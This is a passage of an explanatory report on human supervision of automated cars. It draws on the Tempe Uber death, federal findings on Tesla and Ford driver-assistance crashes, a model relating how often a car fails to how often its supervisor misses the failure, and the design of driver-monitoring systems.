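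Monitoring gaze is still worthwhile, because a driver who is looking at a navigation screen can't respond to a stopped car. Gaze over a longer period may also be informative, since about 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. But a driver whose eyes are on the road 98% of the time doesn't necessarily have a miss rate of 2%.

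The 28% figure, like other results from volunteers, may not apply to public roads. The drivers were on a test track with other people in the car, so they may have felt safer than they would on a freeway.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, drove itself on a mapped route with one paid operator in the driver's seat.

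The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The times in the table come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
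| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, but classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that she will travel along the next lane | Looking down, as the car leaves a curve and the pedestrian comes into normal view |
| 2.0 | Still predicts no collision | Looking down, at the last moment when full braking would stop the car in time |
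| 1.2 | Recognizes a collision course and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software had detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but it kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also added the one-second delay to prevent needless hard braking and to give the operator a chance to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

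The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and she looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. On an earlier lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond.

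The same operator could take over quickly when alerted. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she had control three seconds later. Someone who tested only her response to alerts would have concluded that she was a good supervisor.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes. Uber had made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency while removing other safeguards. It had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. About five months before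 the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The company filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the video. Its occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year, so it had good reason to suspect a wider problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's video. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, had no reprimands and had received an award for her performance.

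The operator's case probably does reveal something about supervisors in general, even though watching television was a deliberate breach of the rules. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and 18 other cases make it hard to treat her as a rare exception. An assessor doesn't need to settle how much she was to blame, because a miss rate has to include misses due to misconduct. Her employment record is more instructive, because a supervisor who isn't watching will have a clean record until the car makes a dangerous error. An employer therefore has to observe supervisors directly or test them with staged failures.

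### Google's trials with employees

Google had seen similar behavior years earlier. In 2012 it lent cars that could drive themselves on freeways to employees from outside the project. The employees promised in writing to pay attention all the time and knew a camera was recording them. By Google's later account, one of them turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone with.

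Google concluded that people trust the technology very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to switch in and out of driving. It gave up on sharing the driving with its users and set out to build a car that would not need them, a project that became Waymo. Some employees in the trials stopped paying attention to the road despite a signed promise and a visible camera. Google published anecdotes rather than a miss rate, so we can't tell from the trials how often they would have missed a real failure.

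Some owners describe themselves in much the same way. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver admitted forgetting to nudge the steering wheel a few times, while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and made them take over.

### Federal findings on Autopilot and BlueCruise

Federal investigators have since found that driver inattention contributed to many crashes of privately owned cars. The NTSB listed inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Both crashes involved Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system.

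In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. It judged that Tesla's checks had been too weak for what Autopilot allowed drivers to do.

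The 211 crashes suggest that drivers often had enough time to react. They don't show how often drivers miss obstacles, because nobody counted the obstacles that drivers noticed and avoided.

In March 2026 the NTSB reached similar conclusions about two fatal BlueCruise crashes. In San Antonio, the car twice alerted the driver to watch the road about 30 seconds before it hit the Honda, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. The Honda would have been hard for anyone to see. Another driver, who avoided it, told investigators that its tail lights and hazard lights were off, according to WTOP News' *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026).

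Eight days later, in Philadelphia, a Ford traveling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit stationary vehicles and killed two people. Its driver was drunk and using her phone. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the automation braked or steered away.

Skores reported that the NTSB found Ford's monitoring had let glances away from the road go unnoticed, while Ford stressed that investigators had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. Both can be true, because the system did roughly what its designers intended, but their design depended on drivers who were not supervising it properly. The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence against supervised automation, since a drunk driver could well have crashed an ordinary car. But when a company sells such a system to the public, some of the people supervising it will be drunk, and the company's estimate of the miss rate should include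 them.

### Full Self-Driving in late 2026

One of NHTSA's two broad investigations of FSD concerns poor visibility. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which is often the last step before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. FSD is supposed to detect when poor visibility impairs its cameras and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact, according to the agency's text in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

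The absence of an alert can mislead drivers who rely on these alerts, just as the absence of a box on a mammogram misled the volunteers. Tesla has updated the feature, but according to further analysis, the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

The other investigation, which NHTSA opened in 2025, covers 58 incidents in which Teslas using the technology reportedly broke traffic laws. According to Condon, the incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries.

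Conclusions from individual crashes need more caution. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The Katy driver had also said that FSD was on, but the car's data showed that he had overridden it. If the Fairfield driver's account is right, nobody was supervising the car, and both the software and the system that monitors drivers failed.

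### Fourteen crashes in Austin

Tesla's monitored robotaxis in Austin might seem a better test, because supervising the cars was the monitors' job. Tesla reported 14 crashes to NHTSA in the service's first eight months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The news site Electrek estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one crash every 57,000 miles. It concluded that they crashed nearly four times as often as human drivers, and *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) repeated the comparison.

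The multiple of the human crash rate depends on which crashes are counted for human drivers. Tesla's safety report gives one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, also used one crash every 500,000 miles, attributed to NHTSA, and got eight times the human rate. The blog post *Safety Drivers for Robocars* also gives about 500,000 miles per police-reported crash, but only 100,000 per "small ding". The table applies each figure to the same 800,000 miles.

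| Human crashes counted | Miles per crash | Expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 crashes compared with that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small dings | 100,000 | 8 | 1.8 times as many |
| Minor collisions, from Tesla's report | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4 times as many |
| Crashes reported to police | 500,000 | 1.6 | 9 times as many |

The robotaxi count includes some very minor crashes. Of the five most recent, two were cars backing into objects at 1 and 2 mph, one was a collision with a truck at 4 mph, and one involved a bus while the Tesla was stationary. Few people would call the police after touching a pole at 1 mph, so comparing the total with police reports is unfair to Tesla. In the fifth, more serious crash, a car driving straight ahead hit a fixed object at 17 mph. Tesla also amended its report of a July 2025 crash to say that someone had gone to the hospital.

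The mileage is uncertain too. Tesla had reported about 700,000 paid miles through November, and the rest was an extrapolation. If some of the crashes happened without a paying passenger, the unpaid miles should be counted too, which would lower the crash rate. Fourteen crashes is also a small number, and a long-run average of anywhere from about 8 to 23 could easily produce 14 by chance. The figures are a reason to worry about the service, but they don't support a precise multiple.

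They are even less useful for judging the monitors, because they include only the failures that ended in a crash. Suppose all 14 crashes came from dangerous failures that a monitor did not correct. If monitors miss half of such failures, the cars failed dangerously 28 times and the monitors prevented 14 crashes. If monitors miss only 2%, the cars failed dangerously 700 times and the monitors prevented 686 crashes. The public record would be the same in both cases, but removing the monitors would double the number of crashes in the first and multiply it by 50 in the second.

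Tesla could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a record of every intervention, with a simulation of what the car would have done without it. Instead, it withholds even its crash descriptions as confidential. In a June letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that Tesla was the only company to do this regularly, and that NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage.

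Tesla later reported no injury crashes in 3.11 million driverless miles. This hints that monitors had not been preventing injuries every few thousand miles, because such a record would then be very unlikely unless the software had since improved a great deal. The software may well have improved, and Tesla also chose where and when to remove the monitors.

### The case for trained safety drivers

Most test miles with a safety driver pass without injury, and defenders of the practice argue that the Tempe crash was a failure of management. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, written after the crash, compares safety drivers to driving instructors, who supervise much less predictable drivers on public roads. It also argues that a car and its supervisor should mostly fail at different times, because people tend to concentrate harder in complicated traffic.

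Even Uber's record before Tempe gives this some support. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 , and a pedestrian vandalized it in two. The test car hit something in only two, a bent post in one and the parked car in the other. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, which is 560,000 miles if every trip covered the whole 11.2-mile loop.

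Uber's cars reportedly needed help about once every 13 miles. At that rate, operators would have stepped in about 43,000 times on this one loop before the fatal crash, though the 13-mile figure may not fit this route. Most of those interventions probably prevented nothing worse than an awkward stop, but the operators must still have corrected a great many errors.

For ordinary owners, the opposing evidence comes mainly from Tesla. According to Gioino, Tesla reported one crash every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on in the third quarter of 2025, compared with about one every 963,000 miles for Teslas without it. People use Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile, so the difference may not be due to Autopilot. If it were, a person who misses many of the car's errors would still be safer with Autopilot than without it.

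Tesla's separate claims for FSD have other problems. In their letter, the senators object that the company compared its own count of crashes in which airbags deployed with a federal count of crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category that includes milder crashes. Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver took over from a failing system six seconds before a crash, Tesla would not attribute the crash to FSD.

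The record of trained safety drivers is more convincing, but it comes largely from cars that needed help often. An operator who has to step in every 13 miles is often reminded to watch the road. Google once reported needing help only about once every 80,000 miles. At 100 miles a shift, an operator in such a car would need to step in about once every 800 shifts, or once in more than three years. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* suggests that cars may pass through a "valley of danger", in which they are good enough to make even professionals complacent but not yet good enough to drive unsupervised. A company that has tested a poor prototype safely for a million miles therefore can't assume that the same operators will be as reliable once the car has improved.

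## Calculating the risk of machine and supervisor together

A supervised car does harm when it fails dangerously and its supervisor misses the failure, so its risk is the product of two rates:

*harm per million miles = dangerous failures per million miles × miss rate*

If a car has 200 dangerous failures per million miles and its supervisor misses 5% of them, ten cause harm. The formula counts every missed failure as one harmful event, whether it dents a bumper or kills someone, so an assessor concerned mainly with deaths should apply it separately to failures that could kill.

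The difficulty is that the miss rate depends on how often the car fails. People miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, so halving the failure rate may not halve the harm. If *F* is the failure rate, *M(F)* is the miss rate of a supervisor who faces failures at that rate, and *H* is the harm, then

*H = F × M(F)*

### Koopman and Osyk's five regions

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this product to companies that test self-driving cars on public roads. They would ask a company to show that its supervisors are alert enough to respond in time, that they respond correctly, and that the car fails in a pattern a person can supervise. The last demand is unusual because it means a lower failure rate isn't automatically better. Their model has five regions.

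| Region | How the car fails | How supervision goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Dangerously, every few seconds | The supervisor should stop the test, because the car isn't ready for public roads |
| 2 | Fairly often, though it mostly works | The supervisor stays alert, and the main risks are a poor response and fatigue |
| 3 | Infrequently | The supervisor loses focus and may respond late or wrongly |
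| 4 | Very rarely, and it detects most of its failures | Even a rather disengaged driver may cope, given enough warning |
| 5 | Essentially never | Nobody can easily tell how well the supervisor would do |

Koopman and Osyk call the region of infrequent failures the "valley of degraded supervision", which closely resembles the "valley of danger" in *Safety Drivers for Robocars*. They expect the miss rate to keep rising as the car improves further, but by then failures are so rare that the harm falls anyway.

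One set of curves is for supervisors who cope well, and another is for supervisors who cope badly. With the worse supervisors, there is a range of failure rates in which the car is less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. The curves are hypothetical. They show that such a valley in safety could exist, but not whether any real test program has been in one or at what failure rate it would begin.

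When failures are very rare, the combined risk depends heavily on whether the car detects them. Suppose drivers miss 60% of failures when they get no alert and 5% when they get a timely one. If the car detects 90% of its failures in time to alert the driver, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%, or 10.5%. More than half of these misses come from the 10% of failures that the car doesn't detect in time.

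### An invented example

The figures below are invented. They follow one car through three stages of development, and all the rates are per million miles.

| Stage | Dangerous failures | Share missed | Harm with a supervisor | Harm without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Improved | 50 | 10% | 5 | 50 |
| Mature | 1 | 60% | 0.6 | 1 |

The improved car fails a twentieth as often as the early one but does five times as much harm. An engineer who looked only at the failure rate would wrongly conclude that it was safer.

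The supervisor of the improved car still prevents 45 harmful events per million miles, so the valley is a reason to worry about the supervisor's attention, but not to remove the supervisor.

A miss rate of 0.1% for the early car's supervisor is optimistic. At 100 miles a shift, the supervisor would face a dangerous failure about once every ten shifts, which is already rare compared with laboratory experiments in psychology. The miss rate is plausible only if the car also makes many harmless mistakes that keep the supervisor alert.

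### When a better car does more harm

Suppose an update changes the failure rate from *F₁* to *F₂* and the miss rate from *M₁* to *M₂*. The harm goes up if

*F₂ × M₂ > F₁ × M₁*

which is the same as

*M₂ / M₁ > F₁ / F₂*

A better car therefore does more harm only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. From the early car to the improved one, the failure rate falls by a factor of 20 but the miss rate grows by a factor of 100, so harm rises by a factor of 5. From the improved car to the mature one, the failure rate falls by a factor of 50 and the miss rate grows by a factor of only 6, so harm falls by 88%.

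The miss rate can't go above 100%, which limits how far supervision can deteriorate. A supervisor who misses 10% of failures can get at most ten times worse, so any update that makes failures more than ten times rarer must reduce the harm, even if the supervisor then misses every failure. Improvements to the machine can make the combined system much less safe only if the supervisor was very good to begin with.

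### Testing the valley on laboratory figures

The best-known measurements of the low-prevalence effect come from Wolfe and colleagues, whose volunteers searched for tools among overlapping objects. The share of all displays in which people missed a tool is the share that contained a tool multiplied by the share of those tools that people missed.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | Misses in 1,000 displays |
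| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

Tools became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose only about fourfold, so misses fell from 3.5% of displays to 0.3%. In a second experiment, people missed 11% of targets when targets appeared in 44% of displays and 52% when they appeared in 1%, so misses fell from about 4.8% of displays to 0.5%. On these figures, the low-prevalence effect reduces the benefit of improving the machine but doesn't cancel it.

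This test is weaker than it seems, because even volunteers who missed every tool at 1% prevalence would have made only ten misses in 1,000 displays, against 35 at 50%. The comparison therefore could not have shown a valley. The step from 50% to 10% could have shown one, because total misses would have risen if people had missed more than 35% of the tools at 10% prevalence, but they missed 16%.

Studies of more realistic jobs have the same limitation, because people missed so many common targets that their miss rate had little room to grow when targets were rare. In simulated video surveillance, people missed about 45% of threats when a two-hour session had two and 25% when it had 25, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon*. They therefore missed roughly one threat per session when threats were rare and six when they were common. Most of the missed threats were blatant, such as somebody brandishing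 a knife. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reported that the radiologists who missed 30% of cancers during normal screening missed 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common.

The airport-scanner phone game comes closer to producing a valley. Players missed 8% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, a ninefold increase. The edges of the two groups, 1% and 0.15%, differ about sevenfold in frequency. If typical items differed by only that much, total misses would have risen by more than a third as items became rarer. Typical items were presumably further apart, and if they differed twentyfold, total misses would have fallen by more than half.

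The shape of the players' curve matters more than these two averages. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, the logarithmic relationship between detection and frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation between items. Suppose each tenfold drop in failure frequency lowers the supervisor's detection rate by 30 percentage points. A supervisor who starts by missing 2% of failures will miss 32% after the first drop. The miss rate is then 16 times as high while failures are a tenth as frequent, so total harm rises by 60%. After another tenfold drop, the miss rate not quite doubles, to 62%, and total harm falls by about 80%. Safety would pass through a valley, but only because the supervisor started out missing so few failures.

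The classic laboratory effect alone therefore doesn't produce the valley. A valley would appear in driving only if supervisors were much better than laboratory volunteers at catching frequent failures, and then lost that advantage quickly as failures became rarer. Safety drivers may well meet the first condition, since they have corrected many errors in cars that needed help every few miles.

### What could make attention fall faster

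Drivers who stop watching altogether are the likeliest cause of a steep loss. Someone who looks away for a tenth of the journey will miss nearly every unprompted failure in that tenth, however skilled they are the rest of the time. If they miss only 0.1% of failures while watching, their overall miss rate is

*0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 10%*

which is the hundredfold increase in the invented example. A volunteer facing a laboratory screen has little else to look at. Google's employees had a whole car to themselves, and *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026) quotes two former engineers' accounts of recordings in which they climbed into the back seat, climbed out of an open window and kissed while the car was moving. The same post quotes a finding by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the chance of drivers looking at their phones had risen more than sixfold once they had a month's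 experience with adaptive cruise control. Presumably the cruise control was no more reliable at the end of the month than at the beginning, so the miss rate may grow with experience even when the failure rate stays the same.

Slower reactions could also matter more than their size suggests, because a correction that finishes just after the time to harm is worthless. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, studied California test reports from 2014 and 2015. Google's drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to take control after an alert, with a standard deviation of 0.53 seconds. If those times followed a bell curve and the time to harm were two seconds, about 1.4% of responses would be too late. Adding half a second to every response would raise that to about 10%. (Real reaction times have a longer tail than a bell curve, so both percentages are probably too low.)

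Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times increased as the cars covered more miles, which they attributed to growing trust. They also found that when the cars handed back control less often, drivers took over less often on their own initiative. Trust could explain this too, but so could better cars, which give drivers fewer reasons to take over.

Loss of skill takes effect more slowly. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to AI systems in general. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* describes a hypothetical car that hands over control once in 15,000 miles, to an owner who may do no other driving all year. That owner would probably notice the request to take over but then handle the car badly. A safety driver who drives home every evening loses less skill, although ordinary driving gives little practice at recovering from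 a bad maneuver that the driver didn't start.

Research on other kinds of automation also suggests that the miss rate rises. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a "lumberjack" pattern, in which more automation improves routine performance but makes people much worse at monitoring and at responding to failures. But finding that the miss rate rises isn't enough to establish the valley, which depends on how steep the rise is.

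### Data that would settle it

To find out whether a valley exists, researchers would need to know how many dangerous failures supervisors caught and how many they missed, at several failure rates. Crash reports include only the missed failures. Companies can estimate the number caught by simulating what the car would have done if nobody had taken over.

Waymo published one such estimate in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), which covers 6.1 million miles that test cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. For each takeover, the researchers simulated what the car would have done if the operator had not intervened and checked whether it would have touched anything. Where necessary, they also modeled how other road users would have reacted. The simulations produced 29 contacts that the operators had apparently prevented.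 The cars also had 17 real contacts in those miles, and one more in 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel.

In 14 of the 18 real contacts another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, which an operator can seldom prevent, and nearly all the events, real and simulated, involved a mistake by another road user. The results therefore don't show that the operators missed 17 failures out of 46. The simulations also depend on Waymo's own models of human behavior. Even so, the real and simulated events together are far more informative than a crash count, because they give some idea of what would happen without the operators.

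Google's earlier figures allow a rough comparison. In about 424,000 miles in California, its drivers made 69 takeovers that the company considered necessary for safety. Its simulations indicated that 13 of these takeovers had prevented a collision. The cars also had nine real crashes.

| Per million miles | Google, California, 2014–15 | Waymo, Phoenix, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contacts that supervisors prevented | 31 | 4.8 |
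| Contacts that happened | 21 | 2.8 |

If operators had become much worse at catching failures as the software improved, actual contacts should have fallen by a smaller factor than the contacts operators prevented. They fell by a slightly larger factor, so this comparison shows no sign that the machine and supervisor together became less safe as the software improved. I would not put much weight on it, since the cities, roads and reporting rules all differed, and other drivers were at fault in most of the actual contacts.

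A proper test would run for months and give different groups of supervisors the same car, with failures staged at a different rate for each group. The rarest failures are the hardest to study. To show that a supervisor misses fewer than 1% of failures, a company needs about 300 failures without a miss. If failures occur once in 100,000 miles, that takes 30 million miles. Staging failures more often would save time, but seeing more failures would also change the supervisor's miss rate, which the test is supposed to measure.

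### When to remove the supervisor

Supervisors can also cause harm. Three of the 12 crashes in Dixit and colleagues' list happened moments after the test driver had taken control. The takeovers may have caused those crashes or come too late to prevent them. *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (Krikorian, 2026) describes a crash with the same uncertainty. Krikorian had once run Uber's self-driving division, where his team trained people to intervene. When his own Tesla behaved oddly in a turn, he took the wheel, and the car hit a wall. He doesn't know exactly what the software was doing.

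If *C* is the harm per million miles that the supervisor causes, the total with a supervisor is *F × M + C*. Without one it is *F*. Removing the supervisor therefore makes the car safer only if

*F × (1 − M) < C*

or, in words, if the supervisor prevents less harm than he or she causes. The supervisor of the mature car in the invented example prevents 0.4 harmful events per million miles, so removal reduces the total only if that supervisor causes more than 0.4.

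Needless takeovers can lead to that point. Schwall and colleagues found that more than 99.9% of takeovers prevented no contact. If one takeover in 1,000 had caused a contact, the operators would have caused more contacts than they prevented. But most of the takeovers were routine and probably caused contacts far less often than that.

Even if a supervisor doesn't reduce harm, the car may not be safe enough to drive alone. Its own failure rate must also meet the target, such as a human benchmark for the same kind of harm. Suppose the target is three harmful events per million miles. Over that distance, a car has five dangerous failures, and its supervisor misses four of them and causes two more crashes. Removing the supervisor cuts the total from six to five, which is still above the target. The company should take the car off public roads or keep it to roads where it fails less often.

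The opposite case is more common. The mature car meets the target by itself, with one harmful event per million miles, but a supervisor who causes no harm would reduce that to 0.6. A company may reasonably remove the supervisor anyway, since paying someone to sit in every car is expensive and a service that never expands can't replace more dangerous human driving. The company should then say that it is accepting some extra harm in exchange for other benefits.

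To apply the rule, the company needs an estimate of *F* that doesn't depend on the supervisor. A low accident rate under supervision only shows that *F × M* is low. By the rule of three, it takes about a million miles without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than three per million miles. A failure counts even if the supervisor corrected it. If an update changes how the car drives, some of those miles may no longer count.

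Relaxing supervision while the car is still in the valley is a serious mistake. Koopman and Osyk warn that companies will be tempted to require less of supervisors as the software matures, when they should require more. In the invented example, if cutting training made the improved car's supervisor miss 20% of failures instead of 10%, harmful events would double from five to ten per million miles. Removing the supervisor would raise them to 50. Uber went from two operators per car to one about five months before the death in Tempe.

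Companies are now making this decision city by city. By August 2026, Tesla's Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On December 2, Uber and the Hyundai-backed company Motional announced driverless rides in Las Vegas, after offering rides with a human behind the wheel since March. The cars will keep to the downtown district, designated pick-up points on the Strip, and certain shopping and entertainment areas (The Straits Times, *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*). Starting in a small area fits the rule, because a company can remove supervisors where it has measured a low failure rate and keep them everywhere else. Motional plans to expand the area, and each new set of roads will need its own estimate of *F* before the cars drive there without supervisors.

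## Designing supervision that holds attention

A company that keeps a human supervisor can still try to lower the miss rate. Carmakers have mostly tried to detect when the driver stops paying attention. In jobs such as airport screening and reading medical images, employers and researchers have also tried changing the work itself.

### Steering-wheel sensors

The simplest sensor detects whether the driver is applying a slight turning force to the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, worked with MIT to study how drivers adapt to such a sensor. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people through their first month with Tesla's Autopilot, which relied on a steering sensor at the time. If the sensor registered no force for a while, the car displayed an icon and a flashing blue light. It then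 added one tone, then two, and finally a continuous tone. At that stage it also slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles, or one every three miles, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). In about half of them, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Only 72 warnings escalated past the first stage. Sixteen ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of those.

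Between the first week and the fourth, escalations per 1,000 miles fell by 64%, but first-stage warnings rose by 26%, and drivers spent more of the time around each warning looking away from the road or doing something else. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before a warning came, and that nudging the wheel would stop it. The sample was small, and nobody drove without the warnings, so the study can't show whether drivers would have been even less attentive without them.

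Drivers can also cheat. Koopman notes that some have fooled steering sensors with purpose-made devices or objects they found around the house.

### Cameras that track gaze

A driver-facing camera can measure where the driver is looking, but the software still needs a rule for when to warn. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examined that rule in the Fords that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The table compares it with the requirements for a top rating from Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating program.

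| Driver's behavior | Ford's system | Euro NCAP requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No warning | Warning after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the timer | 0.2 seconds could be enough | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Counted as looking at the road | System must detect it |

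In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the car's central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. Between and after those looks, he glanced at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance was too short for him to recognize the stopped Honda but long enough to reset the timer, so the system classified him as attentive.

The driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. Under Euro NCAP's rule, that would have triggered another warning unless he had reset the count by looking at the road for two seconds. The car had already warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, so another warning might not have saved anyone.

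Drivers could learn to exploit the stricter rule too. If a two-second look at the road clears the count, a driver could look away three times for just under three seconds, with brief glances in between, and then watch the road for two seconds. Repeating this, the driver would look away about three-quarters of the time without a warning. The rule is still an improvement, because two seconds is long enough to notice a stopped car.

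In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as facing the windshield throughout the last five seconds, though she was probably looking at her phone. When investigators had someone hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel in the same model of car, the system consistently recorded that person as looking through the windshield.

### Why gaze doesn't show readiness

Better cameras could fix both of those faults, but a driver who is watching the road may still not be ready to act. On Volvo's test track, nearly all the drivers who hit the obstacle had been looking ahead. Mueller and colleagues point out that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so attention can only be inferred from behavior such as where the eyes point.

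A driver's mind can also wander while the eyes stay on the road. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases the claim in its title on a study of 60 people searching for common or rare targets. If this finding also holds for driving, a gaze camera can't detect a major cause of misses.

Giving drivers something to do may help hold their attention. Some cars let the driver steer a little without switching the automation off, and drivers of these cars are more inclined to take an active role, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. This doesn't show that they notice more failures. In Volvo's experiments, drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as those who didn't.

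### Warnings, slowing and stopping

When a driver's attention lapses, IIHS wants the car to give two kinds of warning, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds, the car should add a third kind or begin to slow down, as Automotive Fleet reported. Many cars were slower than this in early 2024. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that seven systems did not give two kinds of warning even within 15 seconds.

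At 70 mph, a car travels about 310 metres in 10 seconds. If the automation fails while the driver is looking away, the warning will usually come too late to help with that failure. Its main benefit is to shorten the lapse, so that there is less time when a failure would go unnoticed.

Slowing down helps more directly because it increases the time to harm. Koopman argues that a car should drive more cautiously as soon as it detects inattention, and stop somewhere safe if the driver doesn't respond. The Ford in San Antonio was still doing about 75 mph when it hit the Honda, despite the two warnings. With hard braking, it would have needed about 80 metres to stop from that speed, but about 29 metres from 45 mph.

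Stopping is also dangerous. Both Fords hit vehicles that were standing in a traffic lane, and a car that stops in its lane because its driver is asleep creates the same hazard for everyone behind it. Some cars call for help when they stop, to limit their time in the lane.

A lockout prevents misuse, at least until the next trip. Lockouts became rarer over the month in the Tesla study, but for the driver who had 12 of them, a ban for the rest of the trip was evidently not enough. Carmakers may worry that customers will hate lockouts. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports a survey of owners in which a slim majority of those who had experienced a lockout found it irritating. Once they knew the purpose, however, most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer.

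### Limits that the car enforces and the driver can predict

Designers can also reduce the number of failures that the driver has to catch. Koopman wants the car to enforce its operational design domain by refusing to switch on the automation outside that domain and by handing control to the driver in an orderly way when it is about to leave.

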